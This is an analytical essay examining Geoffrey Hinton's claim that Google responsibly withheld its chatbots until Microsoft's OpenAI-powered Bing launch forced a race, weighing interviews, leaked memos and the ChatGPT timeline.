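# Hinton's claim that Microsoft's Bing launch set off the chatbot race

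## What Hinton said about Google, Microsoft and chatbots

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most current artificial intelligence. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Hinton worked at Google for ten years and left at the end of April 2023. In interviews over the next few days, he said that Google had built capable chatbots well before its rivals and had responsibly kept them from the public. He said Google had little choice but to compete once Microsoft released technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He gave this account partly to explain why he expected no company to stop developing AI voluntarily.

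The chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. These models share a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI also built on it, and the T in the name of its GPT models stands for transformer. The research group Google Brain invented the transformer, according to *T for Transformer* in the London Review of Books.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, setting off what Fortune (2024) called a wave of interest in the technology. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in OpenAI chatbot. Bard opened to the public in March. It was still in testing when Hinton left Google, and it ran on a limited version of LaMDA, Google's large language model, according to Android Central's *The 'Godfather of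 AI' quits Google, fears where things are headed* (2023).

### The wording of May 2023

Most readers met the claim in Cade Metz's New York Times article of 1 May 2023, which gave it three sentences and quoted only two of Hinton's words. In the first sentence, Metz reports Hinton saying that until the previous year Google was a "proper steward" of the technology and took care not to release anything harmful. In the second, Metz writes that Microsoft has added a chatbot to Bing, threatening Google's main business, and that Google is now hurrying to release the same sort of product, without explicitly attributing this to Hinton. In the third, he attributes to Hinton the view that the competition may be impossible to stop.

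So the sentence about Bing may be background that Metz added himself, and the dates give some reason to think so. In May 2023, "last year" meant 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, but Bing did not yet have a chatbot. If Hinton meant "last year" exactly, something other than Bing ended Google's stewardship. But he may have spoken loosely, or Metz may have compressed a longer answer.

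Retellings removed the ambiguity. A summary published the same day by The Decoder (2023) attributed outright to Hinton the view that Microsoft had unleashed the race. It also moved the end of Google's caution to "a year ago", which would put it before ChatGPT. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, kept the phrase "proper steward" but omitted the end date.

In a Twitter post that Android Central reproduced in full, Hinton objected that Metz had implied that he had left Google to criticise it. He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that "Google has acted very responsibly." He did not limit this praise to a particular period, so it seems to cover the launch of Bard as well as the years before it. He also did not dispute the sentence about Bing, which is weak evidence that he agreed with it, since the post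 was about his reasons for leaving.

An interview from the same day is much better evidence. Ben Lazarus of the British weekly The Spectator met Hinton in London ten minutes after the Times announced his departure, and Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*, quotes his argument directly. Hinton said Google had led the field for years and had "behaved very responsibly by not releasing chatbots", which it had possessed for quite a long time. "But you can only do that when you're the leader," he said. That changed "as soon as OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft", which had paid for the computing. Hinton said Google then had "no choice" but to release its own systems.

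Two days later Hinton gave a fuller version at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. The interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, asked why people should not simply stop. Hinton replied that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, and cited Google as the one case of something like a pause. In Coconote's machine-made transcript of the session, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he describes a "holiday" that began in about 2017 and lasted several years. Google had developed transformers first, along with diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), but did not release them for people "to use and abuse". Hinton said Google was worried about its reputation and foresaw that a release might do harm. Such caution, he said, "can only happen if there's a single leader". Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had decided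 to release them, he said, Google "didn't have really much choice".

The transcript garbles some technical terms, but the passage looks sound. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, written for MIT's business school, covers the same talk and quotes the next sentence in nearly identical words. In that sentence, Hinton says that under capitalism "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft". Brown also reports Hinton's view that Google had done nothing wrong.

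These direct quotations settle part of what the Times article left open, because they show that Hinton did hold Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology responsible, whoever wrote the sentence about Bing. He described the event to Lazarus as a handover between two companies and at EmTech as a release by Microsoft, which fits Bing better. He doesn't mention Bing by name in either passage, or treat OpenAI's own launch of ChatGPT as the turning point. He also softened his wording slightly, from no choice to not much choice.

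### The four claims

Put together, the statements of May 2023 contain four claims:

1. **The restraint claim.** Google had capable chatbots and responsibly did not release them.
2. **The trigger claim.** Microsoft's release of OpenAI's technology, above all in Bing, ended that restraint.
3. **The compulsion claim.** Google then had little choice but to release chatbots too.
4. **The single-leader claim.** A company can hold a technology back only while no rival has it.

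The restraint claim is partly about what Google had and did, and partly about why. The trigger claim depends only on Google's conduct, because Microsoft could have ended Google's restraint even if the reasons for it were selfish, as long as the restraint existed. The compulsion claim requires a rival product that threatened Google, and it would still hold if that product was ChatGPT rather than Bing. Prakash reported that Hinton expected Google to be far more careful than Microsoft in how it trained and presented its products, so he thought competition had forced Google to release them, but not necessarily to be careless.

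If the single-leader claim is true, and a company can hold back only while it has no rival, then the compulsion claim follows, because Google had gained a rival. But Google is also the only past case Hinton offered in support of the general rule. The rule therefore assumes that Google was forced, and it won't persuade someone who doubts that. Evidence that Google had no alternative has to come from outside Hinton's account.

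The word "has" is a smaller problem. By Hinton's own account, OpenAI built its systems first, Microsoft then decided to release them, and Google stopped holding back only after the release. If it were enough for a rival to have the technology, Google should have moved earlier. His story fits a weaker rule, that a company can hold back until a rival *releases* the technology, which leaves more room for several companies to show restraint at once.

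Hinton's conclusion that Google did nothing wrong depends on more than one of the four claims. It assumes that Google had decent motives for withholding its chatbots for years, and that it was then forced to release Bard. A reader could accept that Google withheld its chatbots and that Microsoft's move changed its mind, and still reject Hinton's conclusion.

### The versions of 2025

When Hinton told the story again in June 2025, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he described Google's motives differently. In The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a transcript of the episode, he still says that Google behaved very responsibly in not releasing its big chatbots, but now "possibly because they were worried about their reputation". OpenAI had no reputation to lose, he said, "so they could afford to take the gamble".

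Hinton had already given reputation as a reason at EmTech in May 2023, where he named it first. By 2025 he no longer mentioned the other reason he had given there, Google's awareness of bad consequences, and his word "possibly" suggests that he was inferring the motive. The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, raised another possible motive, the danger that chatbots would reduce Google's search business. Hinton agreed that people were now talking about that, but said no more about it.

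This version doesn't mention Microsoft. In it, OpenAI moved first, and the gamble is almost certainly the release of ChatGPT. Hinton also told Bartlett that Google had "very similar things" to ChatGPT "a year earlier" and that he had seen them. A year is much shorter than a holiday that began in 2017. Both can be true if the holiday refers to the underlying technology and the year refers to working chatbots. In that case, Google's restraint over chatbots, which is what the claim is about, may have lasted only about a year.

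In December 2025 Hinton linked Google's worry about its reputation to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and took offline when it posted racist messages. He said in Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI* that Google had big chatbots before other people but grew cautious after Tay, because it "had a very good reputation and was worried about damaging it like that". The article doesn't quote him on what ended the caution. The reporter attributes the change to ChatGPT and the "code red", the press's name for Google's internal alarm over ChatGPT in December 2022.

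Hinton has also applied his reasoning about competition to other companies. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, by mindrevolution, quotes him as saying that Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded out of concern for safety, is "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to keep up with its competitors. He adds that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits, a point he had also made to Bartlett. This overstates American company law, which leaves directors wide discretion, and it fits Anthropic badly, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. But the commercial pressure Hinton describes does not depend on the legal point.

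Hinton's claim that Google had the technology first and held it back has hardly changed across all these versions. His explanations of why Google held it back and what ended that restraint have changed, and whether the story is about responsibility giving way to competition depends on those two details.

### Hinton as a witness

Hinton was well placed to know what Google had built. He used PaLM, one of its large language models, before ChatGPT came out, and said in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) that he was slightly shocked it could explain why a joke was funny. It is less clear how much he knew about product decisions. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he worked half time for Google from 2013 to 2023, and told Bartlett that he could do much as he liked there. He worked on research problems such as distillation, a way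 of moving what a large network has learned into a small one. Nothing in the interviews shows that he attended a meeting where executives decided to hold back a chatbot, so his account of their motives is that of an informed colleague.

Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas, in *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, that anyone who works for a company will "tend to self-censor". On Amanpour and Company he called it dishonest to take a company's money and ignore its interests completely. This is a reason to discount what he said about Google while it paid him. All the statements quoted here appeared after he had left, but he also told Lazarus that one of his reasons for leaving was to praise Google more credibly from outside, so he already had a favourable view of the company when he left and wanted people to believe it.

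His other ties are to rival companies. Google bought his company, DNNresearch, for $44 million. At EmTech he said he would keep his investment in Cohere, which develops large language models and so competes with both Google and OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is a former student with whom he was in regular touch. These ties make a simple financial motive for blaming Microsoft hard to argue, and loyalty to former colleagues is the likelier bias.

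The details of Hinton's story vary between tellings, as anyone's might. He told Bartlett that he timed his departure so that he could talk freely at the MIT conference. He told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he timed it for the New York Times interview. The two events were two days apart and both accounts may be true, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single phrase such as "until last year".

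Deschamps (2025) reported in *University of Toronto to create AI role named after tech pioneer* that Google gave the university C$10 million in December 2025 for a Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence, a sum the university promised to match. The money went to the university, and it came more than two and a half years too late to have influenced what Hinton said in May 2023. It could be relevant to his Business Insider interview, given shortly before the announcement, in which he predicted that Google would win the AI race. But he was less flattering about Google's motives in that interview than he had been in 2023. Hinton is friendly to Google, so attributing its restraint to fear for its reputation is a concession, and on that point his later accounts deserve more trust than his early praise.

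## Why Google kept its chatbots back

The claim that Google showed restraint holds only if it had chatbots it could have released, and Hinton's praise for the company also depends on why it held them back. There is good evidence that the chatbots existed. Google's reasons are harder to establish, because most of the people who have described them worked for Google, and some later joined or founded competitors.

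### What Google had built

The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation that draws on current and former employees. Google's work on chatbots goes back to 2013, when it hired the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who began building several. The chatbot that led to Bard started around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube. Google first described it, under the name Meena, in a January 2020 research paper. It had trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. When people rated whether replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, Meena averaged 79% and humans averaged 86%. Google did not let the public try Meena.

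Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google staff also tested it inside Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, but Fox Business reports that executives did not hold a public demonstration.

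Google let some outsiders use LaMDA in 2022, under tight limits. In May it announced an app called AI Test Kitchen, which it opened to small groups in the United States in August. The app offered three narrow exercises, and in one of them LaMDA would talk only about dogs. Google also invited several authors to try Wordcraft, a writing assistant built on LaMDA. In *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, the novelist Robin Sloan told O'Brien (2023) that such systems impress at first and then disappoint "in a thousand little ways". Other authors found Wordcraft useful for research questions, but it wrote dull, clichéd sentences and showed some gender bias.

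DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had its own chatbot. Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind employee who now leads engineering on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, described it on X in August 2026. *赛博义父Tibo爆料* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese report on the post, quotes him as saying that it was essentially ChatGPT a year early, that it was first called LMChat, and that he was on the team. The report includes no test results or sample conversations, so the comparison with ChatGPT rests on his word. He may be proud of his old project, but as an OpenAI employee he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how early Google got there.

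Google had working chatbots for longer than Hinton's later account suggests. Almost three years passed between the Meena paper and the launch of ChatGPT. The one year that Hinton mentioned to Bartlett fits LMChat, but Google had been holding chatbots back for longer than that.

Google had a chatbot it could have released, at least by the standard OpenAI applied to ChatGPT. De Freitas and Shazeer thought theirs was ready at least for a limited public. They asked Google to let outside researchers use it, and later to put out a public demo. Pichai personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character, which opened its own chatbots to the public in 2022. Shazeer later said in an interview on YouTube that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". A Google spokesman replied that a research prototype is a long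 way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day. LaMDA did have flaws, and people who used tools built on it told Fox Business that it sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. But ChatGPT also made things up, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### The reasons for holding back

Insiders and outside observers have offered four explanations. Google may have feared that a chatbot would harm people, for example with biased or abusive replies. It may have feared damage to its own reputation. It may have thought the answers too unreliable for a useful product. Or it may have wanted to protect its search engine, which earns money from advertisements beside the results and could lose that income if people asked a chatbot instead.

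Google executives told Meena's developers that they were holding the chatbot back because of the harm it might cause. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the project until 2020, said the team had proposed a limited release. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, an early language model, by first giving one version only to researchers. Nemade said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles that Pichai had announced in 2018. He had left Google by the time he said this, so he had little reason to make the refusal sound principled. A company spokesman said more vaguely that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

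Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, gave the same reason to O'Brien four weeks before ChatGPT came out, when Google did not yet have to explain why a rival had beaten it. He said Google did not want people to be able to produce material in bulk without any controls, adding "I don't think it would be responsible for us" to lead the way in that. This is narrower than a refusal to release any chatbot, but it shows that at least one senior person at Google talked about responsibility before ChatGPT's launch. Similar statements made after the launch are weaker evidence, because by then Google needed a good explanation for having no public chatbot. In December 2022, for example, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that the technology carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry reported in *Google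 SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (2022).

The evidence that Google feared for its reputation is stronger. Some Google employees worried that Meena could end up like Microsoft's Tay, which users had goaded into offensive replies, including support for Adolf Hitler. This supports the explanation Hinton gave in December 2025. Google's leaders also cited reputation at a staff meeting in December 2022, which CNBC reported on without disclosing its source. An employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Dean and Pichai had a motive to present the delay as a choice, because they were facing staff who feared that Google had fallen behind, but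 they could have invented a more flattering reason than reputation.

Blake Lemoine, the engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said Google considered releasing a version of it at its conference in May 2022 but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Google instead announced the restricted AI Test Kitchen there. If Lemoine is right, Google most likely changed its plan to protect its reputation, since the controversy did not make LaMDA any more dangerous to users. But his account needs support from someone else, because Google fired him that summer and the account gives him a large part in events.

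Pichai has since put more weight on quality. At a business conference in October 2025, he said the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that releasing it would have been risky. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* also quotes him as saying that Google hadn't got it to a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". This is partly about reputation, because it implies that the public would have forgiven another company for the same product. Pichai also guessed that "in a different world" Google would have launched its chatbot a few months later. He has an obvious interest in saying so, because it means Google was neither behind in technology nor too timid to use it. If his account is true, though, Google was finishing a product in late 2022, which fits less well with Hinton's description of a company responsibly keeping chatbots from the public.

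Dean's account is similar. According to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026), he said the chatbot did not always get things right from a search perspective and had some safety issues. In the version that prompted Sottiaux's post, he said people at Google had felt they might as well use Google Search. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that he left the company in August 2026, but Jay describes the interview as an old one, so Dean was probably still a Google executive when he gave it. Dean's standard was demanding for a first chatbot, since Google had spent more than two decades improving its search engine, though it was natural for a search company. As the technology analyst Dexter Thillien told O'Brien, a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine".

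Sottiaux disagrees with Dean about the reason. He says Google was too nervous to release LMChat, and DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might disrupt Google's business. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), another Chinese report, combines these points into a single explanation, that Google shelved LMChat for fear it would compete with search. The words Jay quotes don't specify what Google was nervous about. Sottiaux built computing infrastructure for DeepMind's researchers, and neither report places him in the meetings where executives made the decision. He also works for OpenAI, which gained most from Google's hesitation and benefits from the story that Google held back its own invention to protect its profits. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, is a rival of OpenAI and has an interest in the opposite story. According to Jay, Hassabis says in a biography that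 many people had seen the power of large language models, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, simply released one without regard for safety.

Some other evidence supports the commercial motive. Fox Business reports that Google's executives worried about how public AI demonstrations might affect search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. But they may have feared that an embarrassing demonstration would drive users away, rather than that a good chatbot would replace search. Google had been running internal demonstrations of search with AI-written answers since early 2022, so it was not refusing to combine the two. The commercial motive is also hard to reconcile with Dean's account, because a chatbot that answers questions worse than Google Search is not much of a threat to it. Dean and Sottiaux could both be right if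 executives were worried about what the chatbot would become, or if the two men were describing different programs. Dean ran Google's own AI research, which was separate from DeepMind until 2023.

Concern for its reputation is the best supported of the four motives, and it also helps explain why Google worried more than OpenAI about harm and poor answers. Nemade's and Ghahramani's statements suggest that the concern about harm was probably real too. Google was plausibly also protecting its search revenue, but the evidence for this depends heavily on Sottiaux.

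### Whether self-interested restraint is responsible

Hinton's word "responsibly" needs some defence if Google held back its chatbots mainly to protect its reputation. He seems to judge the company by what it did rather than why, since he praised it in June 2025 even while suggesting that motive. This is defensible because an unreleased chatbot cannot mislead the public, whatever the reason for holding it back. Concern for reputation is also connected to worry about harm. Tay embarrassed Microsoft because its messages were vile, and a company that fears public anger has a reason to avoid doing things that deserve it.

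But a company that cares only about its reputation will do less to prevent harm that the public can't see. Google was already using an earlier language model, BERT, to help answer searches, where few users would have noticed it. At the staff meeting, Dean said that Google wanted products "more prominently featuring the language model", which suggests that Google had been cautious above all about letting the public talk to its models directly. If Google was protecting its search revenue, that would be even harder to call responsible, because it would have had the same reason to withhold a perfectly safe chatbot.

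Another objection is that a company that holds back out of self-interest will stop when its interests change. The phrase "proper steward", which the New York Times attributed to Hinton, suggests someone who looks after something for others even against their own interests. Pichai's recollection of ChatGPT's launch does not sound like stewardship. He said in 2025 that he had been excited because he "knew the window had shifted". People had become used to chatbots that made mistakes, though Google's own had not suddenly improved. A few months after the launch, Google said it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

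Google's release of its chatbot after rivals had released theirs is consistent with embarrassment having been its main worry, but does not prove it. A company that cared only about harm might also have released its chatbot then, because holding it back no longer kept chatbots from the public. Hinton's praise fairly describes what Google did with its chatbots before ChatGPT, but it is a poor guide to how the company would behave once caution became expensive.

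### The critics of Google's record

Some former Google employees object to the praise itself. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's team on AI ethics, and in 2020 they and several colleagues wrote the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The title refers to the idea that language models string together likely words without understanding them. The paper warned that such models pick up biases from their training text, are expensive and use a lot of energy, and can mislead readers who assume that fluent text is meaningful. It urged developers to weigh the expense and energy use first, and to choose and document their training data carefully instead of collecting everything on the web.

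Gebru says that Google fired her in late 2020 because she refused to retract the paper and complained about the request in an email to colleagues. Google said that it had not fired her and that the research was not rigorous enough. It dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its security rules. In May 2021, it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

The dispute partly weakens the claim that Google held back its chatbots out of concern for the public. A company with that concern should have valued employees who looked for the dangers, but Google lost two of its most prominent ones while LaMDA was in development. The dispute also supports the claim, because Fox Business lists internal arguments over bias among the controversies that made executives wary of releasing AI products. If that is right, Google's internal critics deserve some of the credit that Hinton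 gave the company.

Mitchell also criticised Hinton, telling the Associated Press in May 2023 that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She said he was skipping over harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and hate speech, "to worry about something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise staff protests at Google and was by then president of the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company the same month that Hinton had not supported Gebru, Mitchell and others when they were taking real risks.

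When a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru's criticisms that week, he said they were "rather different concerns from mine" and less "existentially serious" than the prospect of AI taking over. Mohammad Hosseini, a postdoctoral scholar at Northwestern University, objected in West Hawaii Today that Gebru had raised specific problems and proposed specific remedies, while Hinton's warning was vague. He also thought a real whistleblower would describe what was happening inside Google.

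Hinton explains why he ranks one danger above another, but he doesn't address whether Google acted responsibly toward the people who warned it, which is the part of the criticism that bears on his praise for the company. He also told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first". Gebru and Mitchell voiced theirs while still working at Google, and both lost their jobs.

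## Whether Bing, ChatGPT or an older rivalry started the race

Google had kept its chatbots from the public for about three years when it announced Bard in February 2023. Hinton held Microsoft responsible for the change. Whether he was right depends partly on whether "setting off" the race means being the first event in the chain, an event the rest depended on, or one that sped up what was already coming. These can be different events. OpenAI's founding in 2015, for example, might have started the chain without explaining why Google moved when it did.

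### From ChatGPT to Google's May conference

The events ran in this order:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public.
- Early December: Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to discuss the company's plans. The New York Times learned this from a slide presentation, in a January report that Deccan Herald reprinted.
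- Mid-December: at the staff meeting where Jeff Dean cited reputational risk, Pichai said Google had "a lot" planned for AI language features in 2023, according to The Verge's *Google won’t launch ChatGPT rival because of ‘reputational risk’* (2022).
- 21 December: Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red".
- 23 January 2023: Microsoft extended its partnership with OpenAI, a deal that VKTR includes in its account of these weeks.
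- 31 January: CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* quoted an internal memo telling the LaMDA team to put a response to ChatGPT first.
- 6 February: Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard. Selected testers got it at once, and he promised it to the public "in the coming weeks".
- 7 February: Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of the new Bing.
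- 21 March: Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain.
- 10 May: at Google's annual conference, Pichai said the company was "reimagining all our core products, including Search", as Fortune reported.

Google's response therefore began about two months before Microsoft launched the new Bing, and it was large. Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to answer ChatGPT, and that Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products until the May conference. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019 but returned in December for several meetings and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search. According to Deccan Herald, by 20 January Google was planning to unveil more than 20 products that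 year and to demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot.

The upheaval at Google is better established than the name "code red." Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* says Pichai later denied declaring one, but Grant and Metz's evidence for the upheaval doesn't depend on that name.

Some reports of Hinton's departure in May 2023 attributed Google's code red to the Bing launch, but the New York Times had described the code red seven weeks before that launch. The same confusion had already appeared in eMarketer's *Google aims to beat OpenAI with chat and search bot features*. It linked the memo to urgency over Microsoft's plans for Bing, but the sentence CNBC quoted from the memo begins "As a result of ChatGPT".

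### The case for Bing

Although Google announced Bard first, it could have been reacting to a Bing launch that it saw coming. The technology news site The Information reported in October 2022 that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about more funding. By 20 January 2023 it had also reported that Microsoft was working on a version of Bing with technology like ChatGPT's. On 1 February Fortune (2023) described growing pressure on Google to compete with Microsoft, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and building OpenAI's technology into its own products. So Google had good reason to expect the new Bing, and announcing Bard one day earlier looks like an attempt to get in first.

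Bing also threatened Google more directly than ChatGPT did, because it competed for search advertising. ChatGPT could not yet discuss recent events, and Sam Altman tweeted in December that it was a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now". The new Bing ran on a more advanced model and drew its answers from search results.

Microsoft also had less to lose. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why to Patel on the day of the launch, in The Verge interview *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Bing already made money with a very small share of the market, so every user it gained would add profit, while Google would have to "protect it all". On this reasoning, Bing was a more direct threat to Google than ChatGPT was, and Google had to respond to it.

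In the same interview, Nadella made his best-known remark. He called Google "the 800-pound gorilla", hoped that it would want to show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The remark is good evidence that Microsoft wanted a response from Google, but poor evidence that the Bing launch was why Google acted. Nadella was speaking hours after the launch about a response he hoped to provoke, and Google had already announced Bard. He was also promoting a product, and had told the launch audience that "the race starts today", according to Pollack Media. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that he later that year attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance".

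There is better evidence from inside Google. Roth reports in *Some Googlers reportedly aren’t happy about Bard’s ‘rushed’ announcement* that employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". In December, Google's review council had considered products for the company's May conference, including an image generator and a third version of the restricted AI Test Kitchen app. The New York Times did not mention a public chatbot among them. By the end of January, Google was testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard on its own staff, and it announced Bard three months before the conference.

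Bing is the most likely reason for Google's hurry in those last weeks, though ChatGPT's popularity could account for some of it. But Google had already publicly committed to a release. According to Fortune, Pichai promised one "very soon" the week before Microsoft's event.

### The case for ChatGPT

Leaks from inside Google point to ChatGPT. The memo that CNBC saw said the response to ChatGPT "takes precedence over other projects" in the short term, and it warned some employees to stop attending unrelated meetings. Atlas, a project in Google's cloud division, was a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT. Google staff also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT on the same prompts. One prompt was a riddle in which three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers come in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, and ChatGPT counted five.

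Journalists chose which passages to print, and Google's executives knew that Microsoft backed OpenAI, so these documents can't show that nobody at Google was thinking about Microsoft. But the New York Times and CNBC obtained separate internal material in which Google's staff named the same cause. The staff also wrote this material before anyone was arguing about who had started the race, which makes it more reliable than what executives said later.

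Google had also begun to lower its standards by 20 January, when Microsoft's version of Bing had not launched and was known only from a press report. The slides in Deccan Herald's report set a strict standard for the planned demonstration of chatbot search, giving priority to accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products Google had "a lower bar" and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. The lower bar matters more for Hinton's claim than the number of products does, because he was praising Google for its care.

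If ChatGPT was the trigger, Hinton's reported phrase "until last year" was correct. But The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out because it feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI believed it was in a race before ChatGPT launched.

### Google's lead as a cause of the race

Hinton also blamed Microsoft for paying for OpenAI's computing, and Microsoft's backing of OpenAI dates to 2019. That June, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates a long email about AI. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in the field. Scott admitted that he was at first "highly dismissive". Then he looked into the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's, and "got very, very worried", as quoted by Quartz.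 Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* reports that Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. It is strong evidence because Scott wrote it privately, years before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft also had motives besides fear of Google. In 2018 Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, and Scott feared that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", as TechCentral.ie reported.

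OpenAI wanted Microsoft's money because of Google too. In October 2020 Altman texted Elon Musk, his OpenAI co-founder, that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He thought Microsoft was the best way to get the money. The text is among the court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

Microsoft's investment is more likely than the Bing launch to have been necessary for the race, because without it OpenAI might not have been able to build ChatGPT by 2022. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft was also preparing to invest another $10 billion, according to GeekWire. But Altman called Microsoft the best source of money rather than the only one, and Scott's worry about Amazon suggests that OpenAI could have turned to another company.

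OpenAI was founded partly to counter Google. In November 2015, a month before its launch, Musk proposed calling it Freemind, to suggest the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people in every area. By November 2018 Musk had lost confidence that OpenAI could be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind".

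Musk gave the same account when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he said he had decided the world needed a nonprofit AI laboratory after talking to Larry Page about the dangers of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Page had called him a "specieist" for ranking humanity's survival above AI's, and Google then had all the money, computers and talent.

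Musk had an interest in presenting himself as the founder with the noble motive. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the verdict did not depend on why the founders feared Google, and the old emails, including some from his opponents in the case, support his account of that.

In Hinton's account, Google's lead allowed it to keep the technology from the public. The same lead gave OpenAI's founders, and later Microsoft, a reason to compete. Google's holding back of chatbots did not reassure them, because they feared its research, which continued.

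The lead therefore helped cause the race as well as delay it, and OpenAI's founding is a better candidate for the first event in the chain than anything Microsoft did. But the founding cannot explain the timing, because Google kept holding its chatbots back for more than three years after Microsoft's first investment, then changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### What Google would have done without Bing, or without ChatGPT

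After ChatGPT's release, Google would probably have released a chatbot in 2023 even if Microsoft had left Bing alone. Google had moved staff, planned a chatbot for search and told LaMDA's developers to put other work aside, and it gave ChatGPT as the reason in its memo. You.com and Perplexity, both smaller companies, added to the pressure because they already offered search through a chatbot.

The date is harder to guess, but May is the obvious guess because Google had planned around the conference. Google might also have released something more limited than Bard, since it had listed a third version of AI Test Kitchen among its plans for the year.

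Microsoft was interested in a new Bing before ChatGPT came out, so it could easily have launched one even if OpenAI had never opened ChatGPT to the public. Nadella told Patel that he first saw the new model in the summer of 2022, when he asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English, and that he thought it would change search. However, his account does not show that Microsoft would have launched as early as February without ChatGPT's success to encourage it.

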